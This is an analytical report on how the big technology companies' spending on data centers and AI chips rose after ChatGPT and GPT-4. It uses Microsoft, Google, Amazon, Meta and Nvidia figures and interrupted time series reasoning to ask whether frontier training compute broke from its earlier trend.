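# The AI investment surge after ChatGPT and its effect on frontier training compute

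## The event and the questions it can answer

On 30 November 2022 the American AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, as a free research preview and asked users for feedback (OpenAI, 2022). On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, a more capable model. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported that paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately. Over the following years, a handful of technology companies sharply raised their spending on AI chips and the data centers that house them. The four largest spenders, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, together planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

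OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning, or further training, a model that had finished its main training in early 2022, so its release that November did not mark a leap in computing power. The release did make many more people aware of what such a model could do.

GPT-4, too, is older than its release date suggests. It finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, about three months before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI said at GPT-4's launch that it had spent the previous two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It used lessons from ChatGPT to adjust the model in the later months, but the money ChatGPT attracted came too late to pay for GPT-4's main training run. This is easy to miss on a chart that plots models by release date, where GPT-4 comes after ChatGPT.

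The timing of the spending is clearer than how much of it ChatGPT caused. The AI-related sales of the chip designer Nvidia rose more than fourfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research organization that tracks AI's computing resources, says that OpenAI "kicked off the AI boom" with ChatGPT, while LIMSWiki's *ChatGPT*, a reference entry, says that it accelerated a boom already under way. Most of the causal question is which description is closer to the truth.

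### Compute, capital expenditure and growth

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Money mainly buys more or faster chips, but a developer can also increase the size of a run by training for more days or by using more of each chip's speed.

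A frontier training run uses an amount of compute at or near the largest used up to that date. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. It puts the training compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety.

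Estimated training compute rose about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in a little under three years. That is an average growth factor of about 4.5x a year (own calculation, using release dates). A growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied each year, so a quantity growing at 4x a year is sixteen times as large after two years.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips, but not on salaries or electricity. It is only an indirect measure of training compute, because the same data centers also run search engines, rank advertisements and answer chatbot users. The number of AI chips sold also differs from the number running and the number available to leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip used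 as a unit of comparison. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running. The five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the running chips, which they use for research and serving customers as well as training.

More money could change the growth of training compute in two ways. It could cause a rate change, which is a lasting change in the growth factor, or a level shift, which is a one-time jump after which growth continues at the old rate. The table tracks a hypothetical quantity that had been growing 4x a year before an event and starts at 1 when the event occurs.

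| Years after the event | Old path (4x a year) | Level shift (one tripling, then 4x a year) | Rate change (6x a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 48 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 192 | 216 |
| 4 | 256 | 768 | 1,296 |

The one-time tripling has the larger effect for the first two years, but by the third year the faster growth rate has overtaken it. The tripling keeps compute about nine and a half months ahead of the old path of 4x a year, while the lead from the faster growth rate keeps increasing. The two are easy to confuse with only the first year or two of data.

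The surge matters because spending can grow much faster than technology improves. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so a developer with a fixed budget would see its largest training run grow by only about 1.3x a year if the length and efficiency of its runs stayed the same. Growth of 4x a year would then require the budget to roughly triple every year (own arithmetic). Chips don't improve tenfold in a year, but a board of directors could, in principle, approve ten times the budget after seeing a rival's chatbot attract a huge audience. If enough chips and buildings were available, the largest training run would jump even though chips had improved at their usual pace. Since Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to greater scale, the models' capabilities might jump as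 well, with little warning for regulators or competitors. Researchers dispute how likely such jumps are, and the years after ChatGPT provide a real case to check the argument against.

### ChatGPT as a natural experiment

Researchers cannot rerun 2022 without ChatGPT. When they cannot run an experiment, they look for a natural experiment instead. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define this as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups "with differing degrees of exposure". Their definition comes from public health, but the same logic applies here. *Questioning the application of risk of bias tools in appraising evidence* includes sudden economic shocks among its examples of natural experiments.

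The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes a well-known case from labor economics. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05, and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania and found that the higher wage had no effect on the number of employees, contrary to earlier research. New Jersey's figures alone could not have shown the wage's effect, because employment rises and falls for many reasons. The Pennsylvania restaurants faced much the same conditions without the wage rise, so they supplied the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the event.

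No large technology company can serve as an unexposed comparison, because all of them could see ChatGPT in the same week. The companies that responded slowly are also a poor comparison group for those that responded quickly. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* calls for comparison groups that are independent and free of spill-over effects, but these companies compete for the same customers and partly for the same chips, so a large order by one affects the others.

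The timing was not random either, because OpenAI chose the release date and each company chose when to respond. The political scientist Thad Dunning reserves the term "natural experiment" for cases in which exposure is as good as random. *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions* explains that, under his definition, studies with less random exposure are quasi-experiments. Craig and colleagues prefer a broader use, since "as-if random" is hard to define precisely and is only one end of a spectrum. The ChatGPT episode is well toward the other end, so its results warrant less confidence than those of a study with as-if random exposure.

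It does have a dated event and a measured earlier trend, and for that combination there is a standard method, the interrupted time series. The analyst fits a trend to the data from before the event, extends it past the event as the counterfactual, and looks for a departure. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate it on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. They used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart trouble and found that admissions fell by about 11% after the ban. Their basic equation is

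Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3TX

Let Y be the logarithm of training compute, so that growth by a constant factor each year is a straight line. Let T be the time in years, counted from the event, and let X be 0 before the event and 1 after it. Then β1 is the old growth rate, β2 is the level shift and β3 is the change in growth rate. In the invented example above, the one-time tripling has β2 = log 3 and β3 = 0. The faster growth has β2 = 0 and β3 = log 1.5, because 6 is 1.5 times 4.

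Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist that the analyst decide in advance what shape of effect to expect and how long it should take to appear. Choosing the shape that best fits the data makes it too easy to find a break in random noise. For ChatGPT, spending should change first, after a decision lag (the time from a triggering result to the spending it causes). Training compute should change later, after a further delivery lag (the time from spending to a finished model trained on what the money bought).

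That delay is awkward because the method works best when the outcome responds quickly or after a well-defined lag. It suits studies of heart attacks but not of lung cancer, which follows smoking after a long and variable time. For lung cancer, the tutorial suggests using an intermediate outcome, such as how many people smoke. Capex can be the intermediate outcome here because it should react to ChatGPT sooner than training compute does, and companies publish it every quarter.

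The data on training compute are also much sparser than the Italian hospital records, which hold between 600 and 1,100 admissions for every month. Frontier training runs are few, and for the closed models most figures are estimates. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn in particular about changes in record-keeping that coincide with the event. Something similar happened here when OpenAI chose not to disclose GPT-4's training compute, within months of ChatGPT's release.

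They also warn about other events at around the same time. The obvious one is GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. With only quarterly accounts, it is hard to tell which of the two a company was reacting to.

Epoch AI measured the earlier trend in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, so nobody can have picked it to suit the answer. The compute used to train notable AI models had grown about 4x a year since 2010. But this figure depends on which models and years are included. With data that stop in mid-2020, Epoch AI gets 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Over three years, those rates multiply compute by about 33 and about 330 (own arithmetic), so a new model could be far above the notable-model trend and far below the frontier trend.

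Without a comparison group, using the old trend as the counterfactual depends entirely on the assumption that the trend would have continued. This is why, as *Are We in Control?* reports, researchers commonly judge designs with a control series to be more robust. *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods*, a study of hospital funding in Ireland, warns that the method can overestimate an effect when there is no control group. Here it could also underestimate one. If growing training compute 4x a year requires budgets to triple annually, growth might well have slowed without ChatGPT, and a trend that continued unchanged would then hide a real effect.

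The companies' different reaction times help somewhat to rule out coincidence. An interrupted time series is stronger when an intervention reaches different places at different dates, because a single coincidence is unlikely to explain a break that follows each date. ChatGPT reached everyone on one date and only the responses were staggered, so the support here is weaker. Companies with spare cash or plans already drawn up could move first for their own reasons. Microsoft, for example, had helped to build the machine on which OpenAI trained its models, so it already knew about them. Still, coincidence becomes less plausible if a company's spending rises soon after its managers begin to speak of ChatGPT or of demand for AI, and this pattern repeats across companies at different times.

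### The judgments, in order

Five questions follow, and the order matters because each answer limits what the later ones can mean.

1. Did spending break from its path? A large rise is not enough, since these companies' spending may have been growing quickly already. The comparison has to be with the earlier trend, and with the same definition of capex throughout.

2. Was ChatGPT the cause? A break in the right quarter is only the beginning of an answer. What managers said at the time, how long each company took to act and what it had already planned all bear on it, and so does GPT-4.

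3. How long did delivery take? Someone has to order the chips, put up the building and find the electricity before training can start, and a finished model may then wait for its release, as GPT-4 did for about seven months. The delivery lag fixes the earliest date at which new money could show up in a trained model. The exception is reallocation, in which a company moves chips or budgets that it already has to AI training. That can work much sooner and need not appear in capex at all.

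4. Did training compute break from its path? The possible answers are a level shift, a rate change, some mixture of them, or no break that the data can reveal. The last of these is weaker than "no break", given how few frontier runs there are.

5. What explains the answer? If spending and training compute both broke upward, one has to ask whether the sizes and dates match. A break in compute without one in spending would point to reallocation, or to longer and more efficient runs. And if spending broke while compute kept to its old line, the money may have gone to serving users, or arrived too late to show, or been just what the old line needed in order to continue. These possibilities have very different implications for the next surge of money, and the trend line cannot tell them apart.

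## Measuring how much spending rose

Microsoft's capital expenditure for 2025 was about $65 billion, $89 billion or $118 billion, depending on the definition. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the lowest figure, which comes from Microsoft's annual report and is the cash it paid in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The highest comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, part of a yearly tally by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. It covers the calendar year and includes $29 billion of equipment obtained through finance leases, which are long leases that companies book much like purchases. Without the leases, the calendar-year figure is $89 billion. Using different definitions for the earlier and later years can greatly distort the growth rate, so both years need the same one.

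### What to count

Cash capex is the line in a company's cash-flow statement for purchases of property and equipment. It misses most of the value of a server acquired under a finance lease, because the company gets the server at the start and pays for it over several years. Epoch AI therefore adds new finance leases to cash capex. It takes both figures from standardized tags in the US securities filings of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, because the totals the companies quote on earnings calls aren't comparable. Microsoft's total adds new finance leases to cash spending, Meta's adds only repayments on finance leases, and Alphabet's is cash spending alone.

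In recent years, including finance leases in capex has affected the level of spending more than its growth. Epoch AI finds growth of 72% a year with leases and about 70% on its cash-only measure, which runs one quarter longer. Leases made much more difference to growth before ChatGPT. In 2019, they paid for about 80% of the infrastructure of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon then switched to buying its servers outright. Its cash capex rose by 138% in 2020, while its capex including leases rose by 69%. A cash-only series counts that change in financing as growth, which makes the earlier trend too steep and hides part of any later acceleration.

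Figures for 2024 suggest that Microsoft's cash capex excludes its finance leases, and that adding them would not count them twice. For that calendar year, BOND, an investment firm, shows $56 billion of capex for Microsoft, while Platformonomics, which adds leases, shows $75.6 billion. Wachter and Wachter state that the cash figure already includes the leases, but the gap of almost $20 billion would then be hard to explain.

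Fiscal years cause a different problem. Microsoft's year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so Microsoft's fiscal 2023 began five months before ChatGPT's release and Oracle's began six months before. Their annual figures for 2023 therefore mix spending from before and after the release. Epoch AI avoids this by using quarterly figures. Microsoft's fiscal quarters match calendar quarters, and Epoch AI assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

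Including Oracle made little difference to the total until recently. Its share of Wachter and Wachter's five-company total was about 3% in 2022 and 6% in 2025, and rises to 9% in their forecast for 2026 (own arithmetic). Oracle's capex also understates the equipment in its data centers, because some customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own.

The largest distortion comes from Amazon, which builds warehouses and delivery networks as well as data centers. In early 2022 its finance chief said that just under 40% of its recent capex went to computing infrastructure, just under 30% to warehouses and just under 25% to transport. Amazon also reports AWS's additions to property and equipment separately each year. Using that figure instead of Amazon's total only roughly excludes the retail business, because the AWS figure doesn't measure cash paid and some of the machines serve Amazon's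 own shops.

### The annual figures

The table uses calendar years and includes finance leases for every company that has a substantial amount of them. The figures come from Platformonomics' annual *Follow the CAPEX* series (2018 to 2026), with the latest row from Fitzgerald (2026) in that series. All amounts are in billions of current dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | These three | Meta | All four |
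|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23.2 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 47.8 | – | – |
| 2018 | 27.6 | 25.1 | 15.8 | 68.5 | – | – |
| 2019 | 32.0 | 23.5 | 18.0 | 73.5 | – | – |
| 2020 | 54.0 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 96.9 | – | – |
| 2021 | 73.7 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 124.2 | 19.2 | 143.4 |
| 2022 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 28.4 | 127.4 | 32.0 | 159.4 |
| 2023 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 127.2 | 28.1 | 155.3 |
| 2024 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 212.0 | 39.2 | 251.2 |
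| 2025 | 134.7 | 91.5 | 118.0 | 344.2 | 72.2 | 416.4 |
| 2026, January to September | – | 132.0 | – | – | 85.8 | over 515 |

We added up the totals ourselves, and calculated Amazon's figure for 2017 and Meta's for 2021 from the next year's figure and its growth rate. Amazon's figures are slightly inconsistent because they include build-to-suit leases, which finance buildings put up for its use, until 2023 but not later. All of Amazon's leases came to about $4 billion in 2022, so removing them would raise the four companies' growth rate from 2022 to 2025 by only about one percentage point.

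Less data is available for the years before 2017. The growth rates in the 2018 edition imply that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $33 billion in 2016, excluding build-to-suit leases, and that their spending grew 35% in 2017. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, gives $23.8 billion for the four companies in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, which is growth of about 32% a year. The Voronoi figures are weak evidence because the same page gives the companies' combined investment from 2015 to 2025 as $315 billion, but lists $224 billion for 2024 alone.

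The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. By the end of September, they had spent about 25% more than in all of 2025. Fitzgerald adds up their plans for the full year to between $720 billion and $740 billion, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter.

### Growth before and after

The growth rates below are own calculations, and the last row uses the totals of Wachter and Wachter.

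| Series | 2017–2022, per year | 2022–2025, per year | 2023–2025, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft | 22% | 39% | 64% |
| Alphabet and Microsoft | 19% | 52% | 69% |
| All four companies | – | 38% | 64% |
| All four, with AWS in place of Amazon | – | 47% | 73% |
| Five companies, almost all cash, partly fiscal years | – | 35% | 59% |

In every row, moving the starting point from 2022 to 2023 raises the growth rate by at least 17 percentage points. This is the main reason Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives a much higher figure, about 70% a year. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of the five companies' combined quarterly capex from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, and calculates the growth rate from the slope. The line starts in the first full quarter after GPT-4's release, when spending was low. Amazon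 was still cutting back on warehouse construction after the pandemic, and Meta also spent less in 2023 than in 2022.

Measured from full-year 2022 instead, the four companies' spending grew by 38% a year. At 72% a year from 2022, it would have reached about $811 billion in 2025, almost twice what they spent. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 66% to 78% doesn't cover the effect of changing the starting point, because it reflects how far the quarters scatter around the trend line and treats the first quarter as fixed.

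Epoch AI's figure still describes the pace well since spending turned upward. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter of the year, and actual spending was $156.1 billion, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But 38% is the better measure of how far spending rose after ChatGPT, since the flat year of 2023 also came after ChatGPT. A fit that begins in 2023 also cannot show whether growth had been slower before.

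With Amazon included, how far spending rose above its earlier trend depends heavily on the year that trend is taken to end. Extending the 22% annual growth of 2017 to 2022 gives a projection of $229 billion for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft in 2025, and they spent 50% more than that. If the trend ends in 2021 instead, annual growth is 27% and the projection for 2025 is $323 billion, only about 6% less than the companies spent. Nearly all of the gap between the two projections comes from Amazon, whose capex more than doubled between 2019 and 2021 as it built warehouses to meet pandemic demand.

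Alphabet and Microsoft give a steadier comparison. Their combined capex in 2023 was within 3% of the trend implied by their growth since 2017. It was about 50% above that trend in 2024 and about double it in 2025. Ending the trend period in 2021 hardly changes these results. Starting it in 2018, after Alphabet had almost doubled its capex in a single year, lowers the earlier growth rate to 10% and makes the later rise above trend larger.

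The earlier jump, in 2018, shows why one year of growth isn't enough to judge by. *Hyperscale capex reaches $22 billion* (Alsop, 2018) reported growth of 19% in 2017 for 24 large internet companies. Mission Critical's *2018 Hyperscale CAPEX Is Running At 53% Above 2017 Levels* reported growth of 53% in the first three quarters of 2018, partly because Google bought a building in Manhattan for $2.4 billion. In 2019, the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by only 7%. After ChatGPT, the four companies' capex grew by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and it was growing faster still in late 2026. A one-time jump would have faded by now, so the growth rate itself seems to have changed, starting in 2024.

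Some of the 2024 rise in capex may have come from a server renewal that Google had postponed. Google had renewed its servers about every four years, and Platformonomics expected its capex to peak next in 2022, at close to $50 billion. Google spent $31.5 billion that year and did not pass $50 billion until 2024, when it spent $52.5 billion. A postponed renewal is unlikely to explain the further 74% rise in 2025.

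Broader counts show the same sequence. Capex fell by 3% in 2023, then rose by 26%, 53%, 61% and 78% year over year in the four quarters of 2024, according to *Webscale Market Review, 4Q24*. Its tracker covers 22 companies, which spent $304 billion in 2024, as Business Wire reported. Capex also rose as a share of revenue, from under 9% in 2021 to over 16% in the first half of 2025, for the 20 companies covered by Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025).

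A general investment boom can't explain the rise either. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13% of the capex of companies in the S&P 500 stock index in 2020 and 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Inflation can't account for the increase in their share, since it affects both sides of the ratio. Adjusting for price rises of about 3% a year also lowers spending growth only from 38% to about 34%.

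### From capex to AI chips

Chip sales show a large response in 2023, although the capex figures show almost none. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips of each type sold worldwide each quarter, multiplies those numbers by a representative price, and converts the result to 2025 dollars. The table shows totals from these estimates, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
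| First | 3.8 | 22.4 | 42.0 |
| Second | 7.7 | 26.9 | 42.9 |
| Third | 11.9 | 32.4 | 50.9 |
| Fourth | 15.5 | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| Full year | 38.9 | 120.3 | 196.0 |

Chip spending quadrupled between the first and last quarters of 2023. It grew about 2.5-fold over the next year and by 56% over the year after that. Capex, by contrast, was flat at first and then grew faster each year. The computing power bought with the chip spending grew at a different rate, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

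These estimates count chips sold rather than chips in use, and they leave out the rest of the server. A complete server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. The spending estimates also value the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, but they include Nvidia's full profit margin in the value of its chips. A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's would therefore look like a fall in spending even if the computing power stayed the same.

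Epoch AI starts the series in 2023 because earlier coverage is sparse, so the series can't show whether the first quarter of 2023 was a low point for chips, as the second quarter was for capex. Nvidia's accounts help show this. Its fiscal years end in late January, so each covers almost all of the previous calendar year. Epoch AI separates Nvidia's data center revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly AI chips and servers.

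| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate period | Data center revenue | Of which compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first nine months | February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

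Nvidia's compute revenue averaged $2.8 billion a quarter in fiscal 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2023 includes at least $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, so that quarter was roughly normal and the quadrupling that followed wasn't a recovery from a slump. Almost all of the increase was spending on H100s, which Nvidia had begun shipping by October 2022. The H100 replaced some sales of the older A100, but spending on the A100 fell by only about $0.6 billion over the year, while spending on the H100 and its close variant rose by more than $11 billion.

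Chip spending tripled between the start of 2023 and the third quarter. But the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft in that quarter was only about 8% higher than a year earlier (own calculation from Platformonomics' *TGIF #28*, 2023). Over the full year, the four companies' capex outside Amazon's retail business rose by about $7 billion, from roughly $119 billion to $126 billion, while Nvidia's compute revenue rose by almost $28 billion.

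Not all of those chips went to the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest held 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024. If they also bought about 63% of the additional chips, they spent about $17 billion more on chips in 2023, over twice the rise in their capex. Their spending on other servers, buildings and equipment would then have fallen by at least $10 billion. This estimate is rough because a share of capacity isn't a share of purchases. But only a large error would remove the gap, and the simplest explanation is that the companies moved existing budgets to AI.

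S&P Global (2023) reported that Amazon's finance chief expected the company's total capex to fall in 2023, with less spending on warehouses and transport and more on AWS, partly for generative AI.

The companies' total capex stayed flat in 2023 because Microsoft's rose by almost $13 billion while Amazon's fell by almost $14 billion. Only Microsoft's change looks like a response to AI. Amazon had begun cutting its retail building in 2022, so those cuts would probably have continued without ChatGPT. As a group, the companies first responded to demand for AI mainly by changing what they bought, and the large increase in total spending came a year later.

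### Common errors

Many published figures for AI spending count announcements as if companies had already spent the money. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments as of the end of September 2026, but these cover several years and include energy and other costs. Its capex that quarter was $51.4 billion. Wachter and Wachter write that the five largest companies are increasing their capex by roughly 50% a year, from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In their table, actual spending through 2025 grew by 35% a year.

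Announced figures can also be too low. Early in 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta indicated that they would spend a combined $240 billion to $245 billion that year, but they spent $298 billion. Readers can avoid mistaking planned spending for actual spending by checking whether the period a figure covers has ended.

Another common mistake is to treat all capex as spending on AI. By that measure, the four companies would have spent $159 billion on AI in 2022, when Nvidia's compute revenue from all its customers was about $11 billion. Platformonomics tried to isolate the AI part of Microsoft's 2023 capex by assuming that the company would otherwise have spent its usual 13% to 14% of revenue. The excess was about $9 billion, or 22% of its capex, even though Microsoft's spending had responded most.

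The share has risen since then. Worldwide spending on AI chips in 2025 equaled 47% of the four companies' capex, though other buyers took some of the chips. That figure excludes the buildings, power equipment and networks that serve the chips, and the companies don't report their AI spending on these separately. Capex also leaves out some AI spending. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller data center companies such as CoreWeave and records the rent as an operating expense. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four such companies and Elon Musk's xAI had about $17 billion of capex in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. An analyst can add either that capex or Microsoft's rent to the total, but adding both counts many of the same chips twice.

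Changes in definition from one year to the next are harder to notice because each figure is correct on its own. Platformonomics put Amazon's capex at $19.7 billion for 2017 in one edition and $27.6 billion for 2018 in the next, an apparent rise of 40%. But the later edition added build-to-suit leases and gave the growth rate as 19%. A stated growth rate that doesn't match the two published totals is the clearest sign that the definition changed.

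Wachter and Wachter's forecast contains a larger example. It shows the five companies' total spending rising 98% between 2025 and 2026, but it uses Microsoft's fiscal year for 2025 ($65 billion) and the calendar year for 2026 ($175 billion). Replacing the 2025 figure with Microsoft's calendar-year cash spending of about $89 billion lowers the forecast rise to about 86%.

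## How soon each company reacted, and to what

Of the four largest spenders, only Microsoft, whose data centers ran ChatGPT, raised its capital expenditure sharply in 2023. Google's barely changed that year, and Meta and AWS cut theirs. All three raised their spending steeply in 2024. This order fits the idea that ChatGPT set off the surge, but Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and might have spent more anyway.

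Annual figures are too coarse to show when a company made a decision. Quarterly figures are better, and so are the forecasts managers give on earnings calls with stock analysts. A forecast usually reveals a decision before the spending does, because a company orders equipment some time before it receives and pays for it.

### Microsoft

The table shows Microsoft's capex including finance leases, in billions of dollars. The figures come from its earnings calls and from Platformonomics (2023). Those for the first half of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023 are this report's calculations from annual totals and growth rates.

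| Quarter | 2022 | 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 6.3 | 7.8 | 24% |
| April to June | 8.7 | 10.7 | 23% |
| July to September | 6.6 | 11.2 | 70% |
| October to December | 6.8 | 11.5 | 69% |

Microsoft's spending clearly broke from its earlier pattern in the July to September quarter of 2023, when it rose again. It had fallen by about 25% in the same quarter of 2022. The increase from $7.8 billion to $10.7 billion in the spring of 2023 is weaker evidence of a response to ChatGPT. Spending had risen by almost the same percentage in the spring of 2022, and year-on-year growth of 23% or 24% was not far above the average of 20% a year since 2017.

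Microsoft's forecasts changed sooner. In October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft forecast a rise in capex for the next quarter but did not cite AI as a reason. On 24 January 2023, it said customer demand, "including AI opportunities", was guiding its data center investments. On 25 April, Microsoft (2023) forecast a "material sequential increase" and attributed it to AI infrastructure for Azure, its cloud business. In July, the company said capex would rise in every quarter until June 2024.

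The increase in Microsoft's spending after the April forecast was no larger than the previous spring's, so that forecast may reflect a change in what the company was buying more than in how much it was spending. The July forecast is the first clear sign of higher total spending.

These dates could easily be wrong by a quarter. Microsoft's capex in late 2023 was lower than it had expected because one outside supplier's delivery slipped into 2024, according to Platformonomics. The table also leaves out chips Microsoft rented, so the company probably responded faster than the figures show.

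### The slower companies

Google had reason to react because a chatbot that answers questions could take users from its search engine. Reports soon after ChatGPT's release described a "Code Red" at Google, although its chief executive denied declaring one. Google's capex in the first quarter of 2023 was 36% lower than a year earlier. In the third quarter it was up 11%, but Platformonomics still saw no sign that Google was buying many more GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

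More than a third of Google's capital expenditure for 2023 came in the fourth quarter, so it spent at least $10.8 billion that quarter. By the first half of 2024 it was spending about $13 billion a quarter, according to CIO Dive, roughly twice as much as in early 2023. Its capital expenditure rose 63% in 2024 as a whole.

Google may have had computers to spare for AI in 2023 even though its capex was flat, because it was extending the working life of its servers from four years to six and trying to use its machines more fully. It also designs its own AI chips, so it had less need than Microsoft to compete for Nvidia's. But Platformonomics concludes that Google's infrastructure buildout took more than a year after ChatGPT to speed up materially. That delay matters for forecasting because Google had long experience of building data centers and more to lose than most companies.

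Amazon talked about generative AI throughout 2023, yet AWS's capex fell 10% to $24.8 billion, its first decline ever. AWS's revenue growth had slowed to 12% or 13%, which left it with more ordinary computing capacity than it needed. It also seems to have had trouble getting the chips it wanted. Amazon resisted hosting Nvidia's own cloud service for months before agreeing, and in the meantime it received a smaller share of H100s than its share of the cloud market. Part of its delay may therefore reflect a dispute with Nvidia.

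Early in 2024, Amazon told investors that capex would rise that year, mainly for generative AI, but was still working out by how much. AWS's capex doubled in 2024 and rose another 81% in 2025, to $96.5 billion.

Meta's capex fell 12% in 2023, then rose 40% in 2024 and 84% in 2025. The 2023 cut was expected. Meta had raised its capex by 67% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release, and early in 2023 Platformonomics predicted a "big u-turn".

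New companies also joined in. Elon Musk founded xAI in mid-2023, after ChatGPT's release, so there is no earlier spending trend for comparison. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of combined capex for xAI and four smaller data center companies grew by about 124% in 2025, compared with 69% for the five largest spenders (own calculation). The group's spending shows that outside investors were also willing to pay for AI computing, but the estimate doesn't separate out xAI's share.

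### Nvidia's forecast of May 2023

The companies' capex figures for 2023 would have given an outsider little warning of the surge, but Nvidia's sales would have given much more. On 24 May 2023, NVIDIA (2023) reported revenue of $7.19 billion for the quarter that ended in April and forecast $11.00 billion for the next quarter, an increase of 53%. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was significantly increasing supply to meet "surging demand" for its data center products.

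Microsoft's forecast of 25 April came a month before Nvidia's, which many accounts treat as the first public sign of new orders. But Microsoft's forecast covered only one buyer, and an outsider could have dismissed it as a partner paying for OpenAI's needs. Because Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, its forecast was the first good public evidence that demand had risen across the industry, even while AWS and Meta were cutting their total capex.

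Morningstar's analysts raised their forecasts in response. They expected demand for the H100 to push Nvidia's data center revenue to $7.6 billion in the quarter, twice the level of a year earlier. They predicted that annual data center revenue would double from $15 billion to $30 billion by fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. It reached $115.3 billion that year, nearly four times their raised forecast.

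### The lag from three starting dates

The reasonable starting dates for measuring a decision lag are ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Microsoft's announcement of a larger investment in OpenAI shortly before its earnings call of 24 January 2023, and GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. The table gives the rounded number of months from each one to the company's response (own calculations), with the investment column counting from the earnings call. Where the evidence of a response is a rise in spending, the lag ends at the start of the quarter or year in which spending rose.

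| Sign of a response | Date | From ChatGPT | From the investment | From GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft forecasts higher capex because of AI | 25 April 2023 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Nvidia forecasts a jump in sales | 24 May 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Microsoft's capex breaks upward | July 2023 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Musk founds xAI | Mid-2023 | about 7 | about 5 | about 4 |
| Google has its first strong quarter | October 2023 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
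| AWS and Meta raise annual capex | 2024 | 13 | 11 | 10 |

The dates for AWS and Meta are the least certain because they come from annual totals. Spending could have started rising in late 2023 without increasing that year's total, or it could have started rising partway through 2024.

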